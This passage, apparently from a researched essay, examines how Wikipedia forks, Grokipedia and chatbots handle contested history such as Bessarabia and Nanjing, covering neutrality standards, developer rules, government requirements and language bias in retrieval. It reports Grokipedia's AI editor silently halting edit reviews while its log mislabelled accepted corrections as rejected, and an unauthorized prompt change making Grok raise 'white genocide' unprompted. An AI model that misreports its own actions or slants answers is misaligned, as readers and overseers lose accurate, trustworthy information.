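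In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with their Russian Wikipedia counterparts. For each pair, they found the last version the two had in common. Ruwiki's own editors made any later changes to the Ruwiki article.

Most articles, 97.3%, were exact copies. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75%, though nearly half of these had changes only to things like formatting, tags or references. Another 0.92% were unavailable. But the changed articles drew about 14% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and among articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine, the editors had changed 77.5%. Someone who checked a random sample of Ruwiki would find almost nothing wrong, which is a good reason to test a model on the disputes themselves rather than on history in general.

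To classify the changes, Trokhymovych and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarize those in 30,599 articles. Software sorted the summaries into eight groups by similarity. The model then named each group from 20 examples, checked whether every summary fit its group, and reassigned those that didn't.

| Kind of change | Share | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 24.2% | Replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" |
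| General metadata | 18.2% | Updating templates and geographical labels |
| Cultural metadata | 11.8% | Adding age labels to articles on explicit content |
| Terms for the war | 11.2% | Removing "invasion" and "war" |
| Caution notices | 10.4% | Removing a notice that told editors to take care |
| Sanctions | 8.2% | Removing references to Ukraine from the reason for sanctions |
| Medicines | 5.3% | Adding templates about Russian law |
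| LGBT subjects | 0.5% | Various |
| Other | 10.2% | Various |

Changes to territory, sanctions and terms for the war account for about 44%, or roughly 13,000 articles. These shares are approximate, because the same model named the groups, judged how well the summaries fit them and made the corrections. At first, only 1.6% of the summaries in the LGBT group matched its description. But a simple count of sources supports the overall pattern, as Ruwiki's editors most often added links to the websites of the Russian government and the occupation authorities, and frequently deleted links to Ukrainian government sites.

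Trokhymovych and colleagues also suggest that many of the editors may be paid staff, since 53% of edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. Those hours are 11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow, which only loosely matches a working day. They also note that Russian Wikipedia's editors may live in more time zones, which could explain the difference.

The study covers only Ruwiki's first few months and leaves out articles that its editors wrote from scratch. It provides good evidence of how the site treats the war in Ukraine, but little evidence of how it treats older disputes, such as the Soviet deportations from Bessarabia. Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to use the site to train language models.

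### Grokipedia

Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes and revises Grokipedia, which has no human editors in the usual sense. xAI launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, according to PPC Land. Musk had called Wikipedia too liberal. Grok nevertheless copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, which the licence allows, and added material from elsewhere on the internet (Adair 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

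The additions have generally lowered the quality of the sources. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament tended to cite a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's did, and a larger share of low-quality ones. Its article on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave prominence to criticisms of his record as chief prosecutor, including one that Musk had made. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that earlier studies also found that the two encyclopedias differ more, and that Grokipedia uses unreliable sources more often, on political or controversial subjects.

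Nobody seems to have published a study devoted to Grokipedia's history articles. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) partly fills this gap by looking at which articles have the most citations, although citation counts can't show whether the sources support the text. On Wikipedia, the most-cited articles include many political biographies, with Lenin and Stalin near the top. Those on Grokipedia are almost all about places, but they include "History of the United States".

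The best available evidence about slant comes from biographies of American politicians. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 politicians, going back to Andrew Jackson. More than half no longer held office, so the sample includes a good deal of history.

Koch and Posztos ran every sentence through a classifier, software that estimated how likely its author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. A biography's "lean" is its average conservative score minus its average liberal score. For example, Wikipedia reported neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, had signed an abortion law. Grokipedia began the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the conservative score from almost 0 to almost 1.

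In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a more conservative lean on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democrats hardly moved on average, and about half of them shifted each way. The explanation appeared when Koch and Posztos compared the November biographies with a standard score based on votes in Congress, on which negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. They had this score for 1,022 politicians, and the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia roughly followed a straight line:

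$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{score}$$

A conservative with a score of 0.5 would move right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 would move left by about 0.05. The direction changes at a score of about −0.3, so moderate Democrats moved right while more liberal ones moved left.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideology rather than favouring a party. They also find no sign of extra bias towards Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money. But the line predicts a shift of 0.067 to the right for a politician exactly in the middle, so exaggeration doesn't explain the whole difference.

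One possible cause is that Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. If it does the same with historical figures, its articles on a national hero and on that hero's enemy could each read as though the subject's admirers had written it. This is speculation for now. The classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views, so people need to read the sentences to check even the result for American politics.

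Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, and readers can't edit them directly. Readers submit corrections through a form, and Grok approves or rejects them. When the system was working, this usually happened within minutes, according to ThePrint. By February 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 Grokipedia pages and found no decisions from the previous three months. Masnick and Moody, whose site quotes the study at length, give the example of the ChatGPT article, where Grok approved 12 edits submitted on 24 April but every later suggestion was still "in review" months afterwards. By August, 13,002 suggestions from people were undecided, and xAI had not announced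 that reviews had stopped.

The public record of edits was unreliable too. A live feed of edits had stopped working by early March. On 14 March an unidentified person or program rewrote much of the encyclopedia, and the log then began to show corrections as rejected even though Grok had accepted them. On the article about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits were changed to rejected, although the corrections seemed to be in the text.

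Grokipedia became active again in late September. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a new version from the start of October with a redesigned page for live edits. When Koch and Posztos collected the same biographies again on 8 November, the slant hadn't changed, with an average shift of 0.125 for Republicans and zero for Democrats.

Grokipedia also still contained errors. In November, Adair, a journalist and the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 mistakes in its article about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". A second article combined his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Adair also thought Grok was good at finding details and context that Wikipedia lacked. He was well placed to check the article about him, but it is only one person's biography.

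### What a model developer has

| Who enforces the rules | Entry | Appeal | Visible records | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia's editors | Open, with limits on some topics | Noticeboards and an elected committee | Edits and most discussions | Scholars, journalists, other editions |
| Croatian Wikipedia's administrators, 2011–2020 | Through personal ties to the group | Mostly to the same group | Edits, but not the private chats | Local press; volunteers from other editions |
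| Ruwiki's editors | Experts, under the original plan | Within the limits of Russian law | Page histories, with restricted data access | Comparison with Russian Wikipedia |
| xAI, through Grok | Suggestions only | A form that Grok rules on | A partial and unreliable edit log | Comparison with Wikipedia |
| A typical chatbot's developer | Staff and contractors | A feedback button | Sometimes written guidelines; no history of answers | Anyone can question the model |

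Visible records don't help much if nobody can act on them. Anyone could see who had changed Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, but the administrators kept their positions for seven years after newspapers reported the story. An appeal also does little good when it goes to the people who made the decision, or when, as on Grokipedia, the same model makes the decision and reviews the appeal.

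A typical model developer is in much the same position as xAI. The developer chooses who writes the guidelines and who rates the answers, and a historian who disagrees can't take part. Most chatbots offer less of an appeal than Grokipedia does, because a reader who presses the feedback button never finds out whether anyone accepted the correction. A developer may publish its guidelines, but readers have no equivalent of Wikipedia's "View history" tab to show when or why the model's account of Nanjing changed.

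The developer's strongest point is that anyone can check its model by asking the same question a hundred times and publishing the answers. But testers have to save those answers themselves, and they can't see which training data or instructions produced them. They also need something to compare the answers with. Researchers could pinpoint Ruwiki's changes because they had the original of every article it copied.

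Giving a model the text of Wikipedia's neutrality policy doesn't settle how the policy will be applied. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this in *Seeing Like an AI* (2026), which Bayer and Bri also cover. The models identified biased edits with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some flagged bias too often and others too rarely, so they applied the same written policy differently, much as Wikipedia's communities do. When the models rewrote biased passages, they removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but also made many changes that the editors hadn't. Paid raters usually found the models' versions more neutral than the editors', which suggests that readers and experienced editors define neutrality somewhat differently. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones may well do better.

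Unlike Wikipedia, a developer can correct an answer in every language at once, but this power also makes its mistakes more serious. The group that took over Croatian Wikipedia misled readers of one edition, and people could still look up Jasenovac in the English or German edition. A slanted instruction in a widely used model could affect its answers in every language, leaving readers with no other edition to compare them against.

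The easiest protections to adopt are ones that Wikipedia already has in some form. A developer could publish a dated list of its instructions on contested events, with a reason for each change. It could assign complaints about an instruction to someone who didn't write it, and publish the decisions. For the hardest cases, it could ask historians from both sides of the dispute to review the answers, since a mixed leadership seems to have helped Serbian Wikipedia. It could keep old versions of the model available to researchers, so they can check whether an answer changed when the developer said it did.

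## Choosing a neutrality standard for a model

People who ask a model for neutrality on contested history usually want one of five things: equal space for each side, space in proportion to scholarship, the same substance in every language, a separate account for each audience, or no answer. All five sound reasonable, but they lead to very different answers. The Soviet annexation of Bessarabia in 1940 is a good case for comparing them because the events are well documented but their justification is disputed.

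### Five answers about Bessarabia

Russia annexed Bessarabia, the eastern part of the principality of Moldavia, in 1812. In 1918, after the Russian Empire collapsed, Bessarabia's assembly voted to join Romania. Romanian troops were already in the region when it voted. The Soviet government never recognized the union. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression treaty, the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact. In a secret protocol to the treaty, Germany said it had no political interest in Bessarabia.

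On 26 June 1940 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded that Romania hand over Bessarabia along with northern Bukovina, which had never been part of the Russian Empire. Romania gave in, and Soviet troops crossed the border on 28 June. A year later the Soviet authorities deported more than 20,000 people from the annexed territory.

Nearly all of this is documented fact. The exact number of deportees is less certain, partly because different counts cover different areas. Whether the Soviet Union was recovering land or seizing it is a matter of interpretation, and the choice between "annexation", "occupation", "liberation" and "reunification" is a dispute over names. Molotov's claim that Bessarabia's people were mainly Ukrainian was false. Ukrainians made up about 11% of the population in the Romanian census of 1930, and even in Russia's own census of 1897 they made up about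 20%, against nearly 48% for Moldovans.

| Standard | Rule | Answer on Bessarabia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Each side gets the same amount of text and the same treatment | One paragraph on the Romanian case and an equally long one on the Soviet case |
| Due weight | Space follows support among historians who have studied the evidence; settled facts need no attribution | The ultimatum, protocol and deportations as fact, with a short explanation of the Soviet claim |
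| Same substance | Core claims and named positions stay the same in every language | Romanian, Russian and English readers all learn of the ultimatum, the deportations and the dispute over 1918 |
| Separate accounts | Each public gets the account that prevails there | "Occupation" in Romanian, "reunification" in Russian |
| Declining | The model does not discuss disputed events | A polite refusal, or a few lines about the region's rivers |

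### Equal space for each side

Giving each side equal space is the least demanding standard for a developer, because nobody at the company has to decide who was right about 1918 and anyone can check the result by counting words. Readers also seem to like such answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 questions. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. One of these answers, on the death penalty, acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides.

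But the dispute over the death penalty is largely about values, and people on both sides can agree on the facts. Equal space works badly when one side has its facts wrong. Molotov's claim about the Ukrainian majority would get as much space as the two censuses that contradict it, and a government could gain more just by inventing another claim. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, warns about this kind of false balance. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the American experiment, also told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct.

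Defenders of balance can reply that an answer should include only positions consistent with the evidence. The standard then works for questions such as whether the 1918 vote gave Romania a good claim to Bessarabia, but checking the evidence has already settled most of the answer. Someone also has to choose which sides to include. An answer that balanced Romania against Russia would leave out Moldova and Ukraine, which hold the land today.

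The best example of giving each side equal space is a school textbook. Israeli and Palestinian teachers working with the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East wrote two accounts of the same events and printed them side by side, with blank space between them for pupils' notes. Pupils could compare the accounts over several lessons with a teacher's help. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question gets two paragraphs without that time or help. The format was controversial even for a classroom, and Israel's education ministry stopped a high school from using the book in 2010.

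### Weight in proportion to scholarship

Someone who asks about 1940 usually wants to know what happened, not just who says what. Most people can't go to the archives, so agreement among those who have is the best evidence available to them. That is the case for due weight, which here means weighting each view by its support among historians.

Under OpenAI's public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), models should describe the significant views, make the strongest argument for each, and divide attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, since a claim can be popular throughout a country with hardly any evidence behind it. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, but for history the sensible reading is acceptance among historians.

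However, a historian's country also affects what they write. Under communist rule, historians in Romania and Soviet Moldavia wrote within limits that the party set, so anyone who measured agreement by counting their books would mistake censorship for consensus. Historians who can write freely still tend to use their own country's archives and write in its language, which is partly why Creanga and colleagues found so few shared sources on the Battle of Posada.

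Relying on English sources adds another distortion. Staff at an American company will mostly read what is available in English, and little has been written in English about Bessarabia. The work of a handful of authors could determine how much space the model gives each view in every language.

Developers can still use scholarship as the standard if they judge how strong each source is as evidence rather than how many sources support each side. As with Nanjing, they should give the most weight to agreement between scholars in different countries and to admissions that embarrass the side making them. The Soviet Congress of People's Deputies condemned the secret protocols and declared them void in December 1989, which is better evidence about them than another Romanian monograph would be. Work by Romanian historians on the pressure on the 1918 assembly deserves the same weight.

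If historians still divide along national lines, the model's answer should say so, because this helps readers judge what they are told. Replacing scholarship with government statements, public opinion or the quantity of text on the web would not reduce this bias, and these sources have fewer citations and no peer review.

### The same substance in every language

Due weight governs what goes into an answer, but a developer could apply it in English and never notice that the Russian answer is different. The answers to the radio question showed that this happens even on mild subjects. Under the same-substance standard, readers should get the same facts in every language.

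Fisher and colleagues call the general idea uniform neutrality and write it like this:

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

Here M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two different sets of information about the user, such as their location. For example, someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a liberal state and a conservative one. A tester can treat the language of the question as part of K and L.

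"Approximately equal" is too loose for history, because two answers can match almost word for word and differ only in whether they mention the deportations. A stricter version starts with two lists, which the developer writes before testing anything. One contains the core claims about the event and the form each should take: plain fact, range or attributed view. The other contains the positions that an answer has to name, with the people or institutions that hold them. The model meets the standard if three things are true in every language:

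1. The answer includes every core claim, in the form on the list.
2. It names every listed position and attributes it to the same holder.
3. Anything that appears only in some languages carries a label marking it as local, and none of it contradicts a core claim.

For Bessarabia, the core claims might be the 1918 vote, the secret protocol, the ultimatum, the entry of Soviet troops and the deportations. An answer in Russian that called the ultimatum a "request" and omitted the deportations would fail on two of the five. An answer in Romanian could add a sentence about how Romanian schools teach the subject, as long as it clearly labelled it as such. Tone, length and the spelling of place names can vary. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers need many answers in each language before they can attribute a missing claim to the language.

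OpenAI has made a very similar promise about how it adapts its products to different countries. It says that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", and it promises to identify anything it adds. Comparing the two lists would not fully test balance, because two answers could contain the same five claims while one spent a paragraph on the deportations and the other half a sentence. A full test would also have to compare how much space each answer gives to each claim.

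A model could meet this standard by giving the same wrong account in every language. More likely, the shared account would be the English one, and people in Moldova would get a translated American summary of their own history. The standard therefore needs due weight alongside it, and the people who draft the core claims need to be able to read Romanian, Russian and Ukrainian.

France and Germany have shown that a shared account is possible. From 2006, publishers in the two countries issued a joint history textbook for secondary schools, with the same content in French and German. It included sections on how French and German views of a subject differed, much as the rule on labelling local material requires. But this was sixty years after the Second World War, and both governments wanted the project to succeed, while neither condition holds for Russia and its neighbours today.

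### A separate account for each public

Many people would object that a company in California should not give Moldovans an approved account of what happened in 1940. A nation has some right to tell its own story, and readers may trust an account more if it comes from their own tradition. Fisher and colleagues discuss a version of this approach for individual users, called reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors each user's bias. Users get answers that suit them, and the developer avoids imposing one slant on everyone, but this may also entrench users' existing beliefs.

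Online maps have shown different versions to different countries for years. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Google Maps showed Russian users a solid border between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, while most other users saw a dashed line. Since February 2025, it has shown "Gulf of America" to people in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to people in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. This kept the product available in countries that disagree. But maps are a weaker precedent for text than they seem, because a map has to draw a line and has little room to explain it, while a paragraph can give both names and explain why there are two.

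It is also hard to say which account prevails in a country. In June 2010 Moldova's acting president, Mihai Ghimpu, declared 28 June the Day of Soviet Occupation, and the Constitutional Court struck down the decree within weeks. A model that gave Moldovans their country's account would have to favor one side of that dispute.

In other countries, the prevailing account may be the one people can safely repeat. In 2016 a Russian court fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic, for reposting a text that said the Soviet Union and Germany jointly attacked Poland in 1939. If a model adopted the prevailing Russian account, its answers would partly reflect which claims Russia prosecutes.

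A better way to respect people's choices is to let them ask for a particular viewpoint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so that hints don't shift the model's factual stance. Asking a question in Russian is not an explicit instruction to give the Russian government's view. Someone who wants the best Soviet argument for taking Bessarabia can ask for it and will know what kind of answer to expect.

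### Declining to answer

A model that refuses to discuss Bessarabia can't mislead anyone about it, and the user can see the refusal immediately. Avoidance, Fisher and colleagues' term for offering related facts instead of an answer, is harder to spot.

OpenAI gives an example about Tiananmen Square in Beijing, where the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. It prohibits a model from replying that the subject is beyond its scope, and from describing the square's monuments and parades while leaving out the massacre.

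OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing event is "itself a form of agenda" because it supports whatever story already prevails. Silence about Bessarabia, for example, would favour the version each reader learned at school.

Refusals can also make a model biased overall, even if every answer it gives is accurate. After Romania retook Bessarabia in 1941, Romanian and German forces murdered tens of thousands of Jews there. A model would be badly biased if it described those murders but refused to discuss the Soviet deportations from the region, or the other way round.

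Supporters of refusal might want to keep it for events so recent that there is hardly any reliable evidence. Even then, a model would be more useful if it explained what is known and what isn't. This reason for refusing doesn't apply to the events of 1940, for which reliable evidence exists.

The best choice for most disputes is to combine due weight, which governs the content of the answer, with the same-substance standard, which keeps that content constant across languages. Equal space is still useful within an answer when historians are split fairly evenly over an interpretation. Some readers in every country will dislike the resulting answers.

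### Whether neutrality is possible

Any choice between standards assumes that some answers are more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because even moderate views are a political position, so no point on the political spectrum is neutral. They also argue that staying out of a conflict tends to help the stronger side. Nobody can confirm that a policy was neutral, they add, because its effects are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know its makers' intentions.

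Language models are also hard to make neutral because the people who write their training text and rate their answers have biases. Their output is partly random too, so a model could be neutral on average and still give a particular reader a slanted answer.

For history, this argument is most convincing when applied to framing. If an account of Bessarabia begins in 1812, Russia is the first to take the land. If it begins in 1918, Romania is the first. If it begins in August 1939, the Soviet Union enters as Hitler's partner. All three accounts could consist entirely of true sentences. The argument is much weaker against single claims, such as whether Molotov sent an ultimatum, because there is no middle position between yes and no.

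Fisher and colleagues don't want developers to give up. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to get closer to it:

| Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users and may withhold something they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | Can confuse people or hint at an opinion |
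| Reasonable pluralism | The answer presents all reasonable views | Long answers, and people disagree about what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label tells the user that an answer is biased | The biased answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Similar questions get consistent answers, whoever asks | Little room for personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's bias | May reinforce that bias |
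| System transparency | The developer documents the model's overall biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers, and some groups can't afford to build a model |

None of these techniques uses the strength of the evidence to decide how much space a view gets. Reasonable pluralism comes closest because it leaves out unreasonable views, but it doesn't rank the others. That may be enough for political opinions, the main concern of Fisher and colleagues, but it isn't enough for history, where one reasonable estimate can rest on much better records than another.

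The researchers also checked which techniques models were already using. They thought a model should directly answer questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much less often, presenting several views 68.8% of the time and avoiding the question another 16.7%.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and the two people who checked a small sample reached 75% agreement. The models are also old now. But the result shows how a habit that is appropriate in a debate about taxes can spread to questions that should get a plain answer.

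Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings and their likely sources. Developers could adapt this to history quite easily. For each major dispute, they could publish the date at which the model's account begins, its naming rule and the main scholarship it relied on. Readers would still get one framing, but they could find out which one and why. This wouldn't fully protect them, because biased models can influence people who know about the bias, as Fisher and colleagues note.

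### Who defines neutrality

A different objection concerns who gets to define neutrality. Heather Ford, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney who has studied Wikipedia for 15 years, expands on it in *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025), which discusses the Wikimedia Foundation's guidance for researchers, then still a draft. The draft defines neutrality by how people edit, not necessarily by what they produce. Ford thinks this definition frees Wikipedia, its editors and the Foundation from responsibility for what the articles say.

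The draft also described the Foundation as a steward without day-to-day editorial control. Ford replies that organizations which support the production of knowledge always shape it. For example, the Foundation decides which gaps in coverage get grants and how to respond to technology companies that break the terms of Wikipedia's licence. The draft advised researchers to ask whether what they said about their work would make Wikipedia "weaker or stronger", which leaves little room for anyone who thinks Wikipedia is already too dominant. Ford's criticism is that such a powerful institution is telling its critics how to hold it to account, not that Wikipedia isn't neutral.

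Researchers need to understand the Foundation's definition to tell whether editors broke a rule. But Ford is right that it shouldn't be the only test, and AI companies' own standards shouldn't be the only test of their models either. Along with its account of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI released tests of whether its models comply with the spec. A model could do well on such tests and still mislead readers about Bessarabia if the rules don't cover where an account should begin. Outsiders need to check the answers against the historical evidence as well as the developer's promises.

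### What developers promise

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Besides requiring proportionate attention, OpenAI tells models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive subjects unless quoting or citing someone. It also warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the rules clarifies how models should treat false or unsupported premises. This matters for history because people often build claims into their questions, as in "Why did Bessarabia's Ukrainian majority want to join the Soviet Union?"

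OpenAI wants its models to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, for example when a user asks whether genocide is justified. But people arguing about history usually ask whether a particular event was genocide, and the rule doesn't help the model answer that.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also override the objectivity rule, so a company could offer a history tutor that argues for one side. OpenAI acknowledges that the person using such a product may not know about the override. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. It admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

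Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for Claude models. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested subjects, use neutral terms and be reticent about its own opinions, but to speak plainly when the evidence is clear. This is close to OpenAI's position. The main difference is that Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and gives fewer worked examples, which makes it harder for an outsider to predict what Claude should say about a particular event.

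Google's published guidance for its Gemini app is much shorter. In it, Google promises a range of views on contested political subjects unless the user asks for a single perspective. That approach would suit the argument over the 1918 vote, but the guidance includes no way to separate such arguments from denial.

xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its Grok model in May 2025, after somebody changed them without authorization and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A version from that July told Grok to find sources "representing all parties" when it dealt with subjective claims, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Taken literally, this leans towards equal space, and the Soviet foreign ministry would count as one of the parties. xAI changes these instructions often, so any description of them may soon be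 out of date.

DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, publishes technical papers and terms of use but doesn't seem to have issued a comparable public statement of how its models should handle disputed events. The state sets much of this policy for Chinese companies.

### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring language models bought by US federal agencies to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is a sound rule for death tolls. The order also requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and it forbids developers from intentionally building in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

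The same order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour. Critics can fairly object that an order on neutrality singles out one side's ideas. The order was partly a response to a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. But it doesn't specify who decides what is historically accurate. An official could treat a well-supported account of slavery or segregation as dogma, and the developer would have no obvious way under the order to prove otherwise.

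Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 made the order less drastic in practice. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, ask vendors for documents about how their models work, and give users a way to report bad answers. There is no official list of correct answers about the past. A company that already publishes its rules can probably comply mostly by submitting documents. The order covers only federal purchases, but a developer may well prefer to train one model for everyone.

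China's interim rules on generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit, among other things, content that harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but don't specify what to do when accuracy would harm the country's image.

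Chinese rules require models to answer some sensitive questions as well as refuse others. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies have to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, its history, and its heroes and martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these. On some parts of the past, then, a Chinese model has to give an answer, and that answer has to be acceptable to the authorities.

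These demands conflict directly over the Nanjing Massacre. An answer that gave historians' range for the death toll and mentioned China's official figure separately would acknowledge uncertainty, as the American order requires. But in China, a provider that presented the official figure as one claim among several would take a serious risk. Compromise is even harder on Tiananmen, because OpenAI's example of a good answer describes both the massacre and the censorship of it.

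A developer that operates under both governments therefore can't keep the same substance everywhere. OpenAI's rule on localization includes an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI promises that if the law forces it to leave something out, each affected answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This is a good policy, since a reader who knows about a gap can look elsewhere. But a government that bans a subject may also ban the notice. The developer would then have to mislead its readers or leave the country.

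## Finding sources and writing the answer

A developer that has chosen due weight, with the same substance in every language, still has to get the model to write that way. Suppose a student in Canada asks in English what happened in Nanjing in December 1937. For contested history, it is better for the model to search first, because if it answers from memory, nobody can tell which historians it relied on. It can then check where the documents come from, list their claims, find the conflicts, decide how to state each claim, and write the answer.

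Many answers involve no search. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered most questions from logged-out free users without searching. A developer could list contested events and require the model to search before answering questions about them, but those answers would take longer.

### Searching in the parties' languages

An English search on Nanjing will mostly return English pages. Some are excellent, but the Japanese army's records and most of the arguments about them are in Japanese. Much of the survivors' testimony is in Chinese. The model should search in all three languages, using the names each side uses for the event. A search that only translated the English name into Japanese could miss good work by historians who write *Nankin jiken* ("Nanjing Incident").

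A search across a single pool of documents in several languages may still return mostly documents in one language. Search software commonly converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Texts in the same language tend to score as more similar, even when a text in another language has the same meaning.

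Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, measured this with 170 documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, which no model could remember from training. The documents were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and some contradicted each other. The researchers ran 43 questions in each language through eight embedding models. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, compared with about 20% for an even mix.

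Many systems then use a second program, a reranker, to reorder the search results. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested rerankers on trivia questions in 13 languages. With one popular reranker, more than 70% of the top five documents were in English or the language of the question. The researchers then had a model answer from each language's documents separately and kept the best answer. With one model, this raised the average score from 48.9 to 63.6. Better ranking alone probably wouldn't raise the score that much, because choosing the best of several answers requires knowing the right one. But the increase shows that the search had found useful documents and the reranker had put them too low.

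Some preference for the reader's language is reasonable, because readers can check those pages themselves. *MLAIRE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating multilingual search, also cites studies of real search engines in which users preferred results in their own language. A preference for English may be partly justified too, at least on the usual tests. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that the documents containing the right answers in those tests are disproportionately English.

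One good page in any language is enough to answer a trivia question, but a search about Nanjing that returns no Japanese pages leaves out most of the historians on one side. The simplest remedy is to rank the documents in each language separately and reserve places for each language, for example the best five documents in Chinese, Japanese and English. The developer has to decide in advance which languages to include for each dispute. For Bessarabia, these would include Ukrainian as well as Romanian and Russian.

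### When the documents disagree

A model given documents from both sides may still use only one. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave models two documents, usually in different languages, and checked which one they used. The answer came from a document in the question's language 42% of the time and from one in another language 30%. Only 9% of answers used both documents, and the rest used neither.

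The preference was strongest when the documents contradicted each other. On those questions, models followed the document in the question's language 35% of the time and the foreign-language document 12% of the time. When only one document contained the fact, its language made almost no difference. A user who already knows what the foreign-language source contains can therefore get that information by asking a specific question, but most people don't know what to ask for.

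That experiment used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (*Where's Waldo?*, 2026) found much the same pattern in newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They looked for facts that editors had added to a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but that the English article lacked. They gave each model both articles and asked about the fact in both languages. The five larger models usually found it whichever language the question was in, while three small ones did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when asked in English.

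The researchers then had a model insert a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date or number, into the English article. The eight models gave the original version more often when the question was in the other language than when it was in English, by an average of 55.7 percentage points. Swapping the two versions reversed the effect. When the original fact was in the English article, GPT-5.5 gave it in answer to 76.5% of the English questions and 20.4% of those in the other language.

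These conflicts were artificial, and neither article mentioned the other's version. A good book on Nanjing usually discusses rival estimates, which gives the model more information about the dispute. Still, the study tested something quite close to a Chinese page giving one death toll and a Japanese page giving another.

*Where's Waldo?* also reports that extra training reduced the gap in one small model from 63.0 points to 1.5 by teaching it to give the original answer in both languages. This method requires someone to know which document is right, and it would be wrong to train a model this way on a death toll with several defensible figures.

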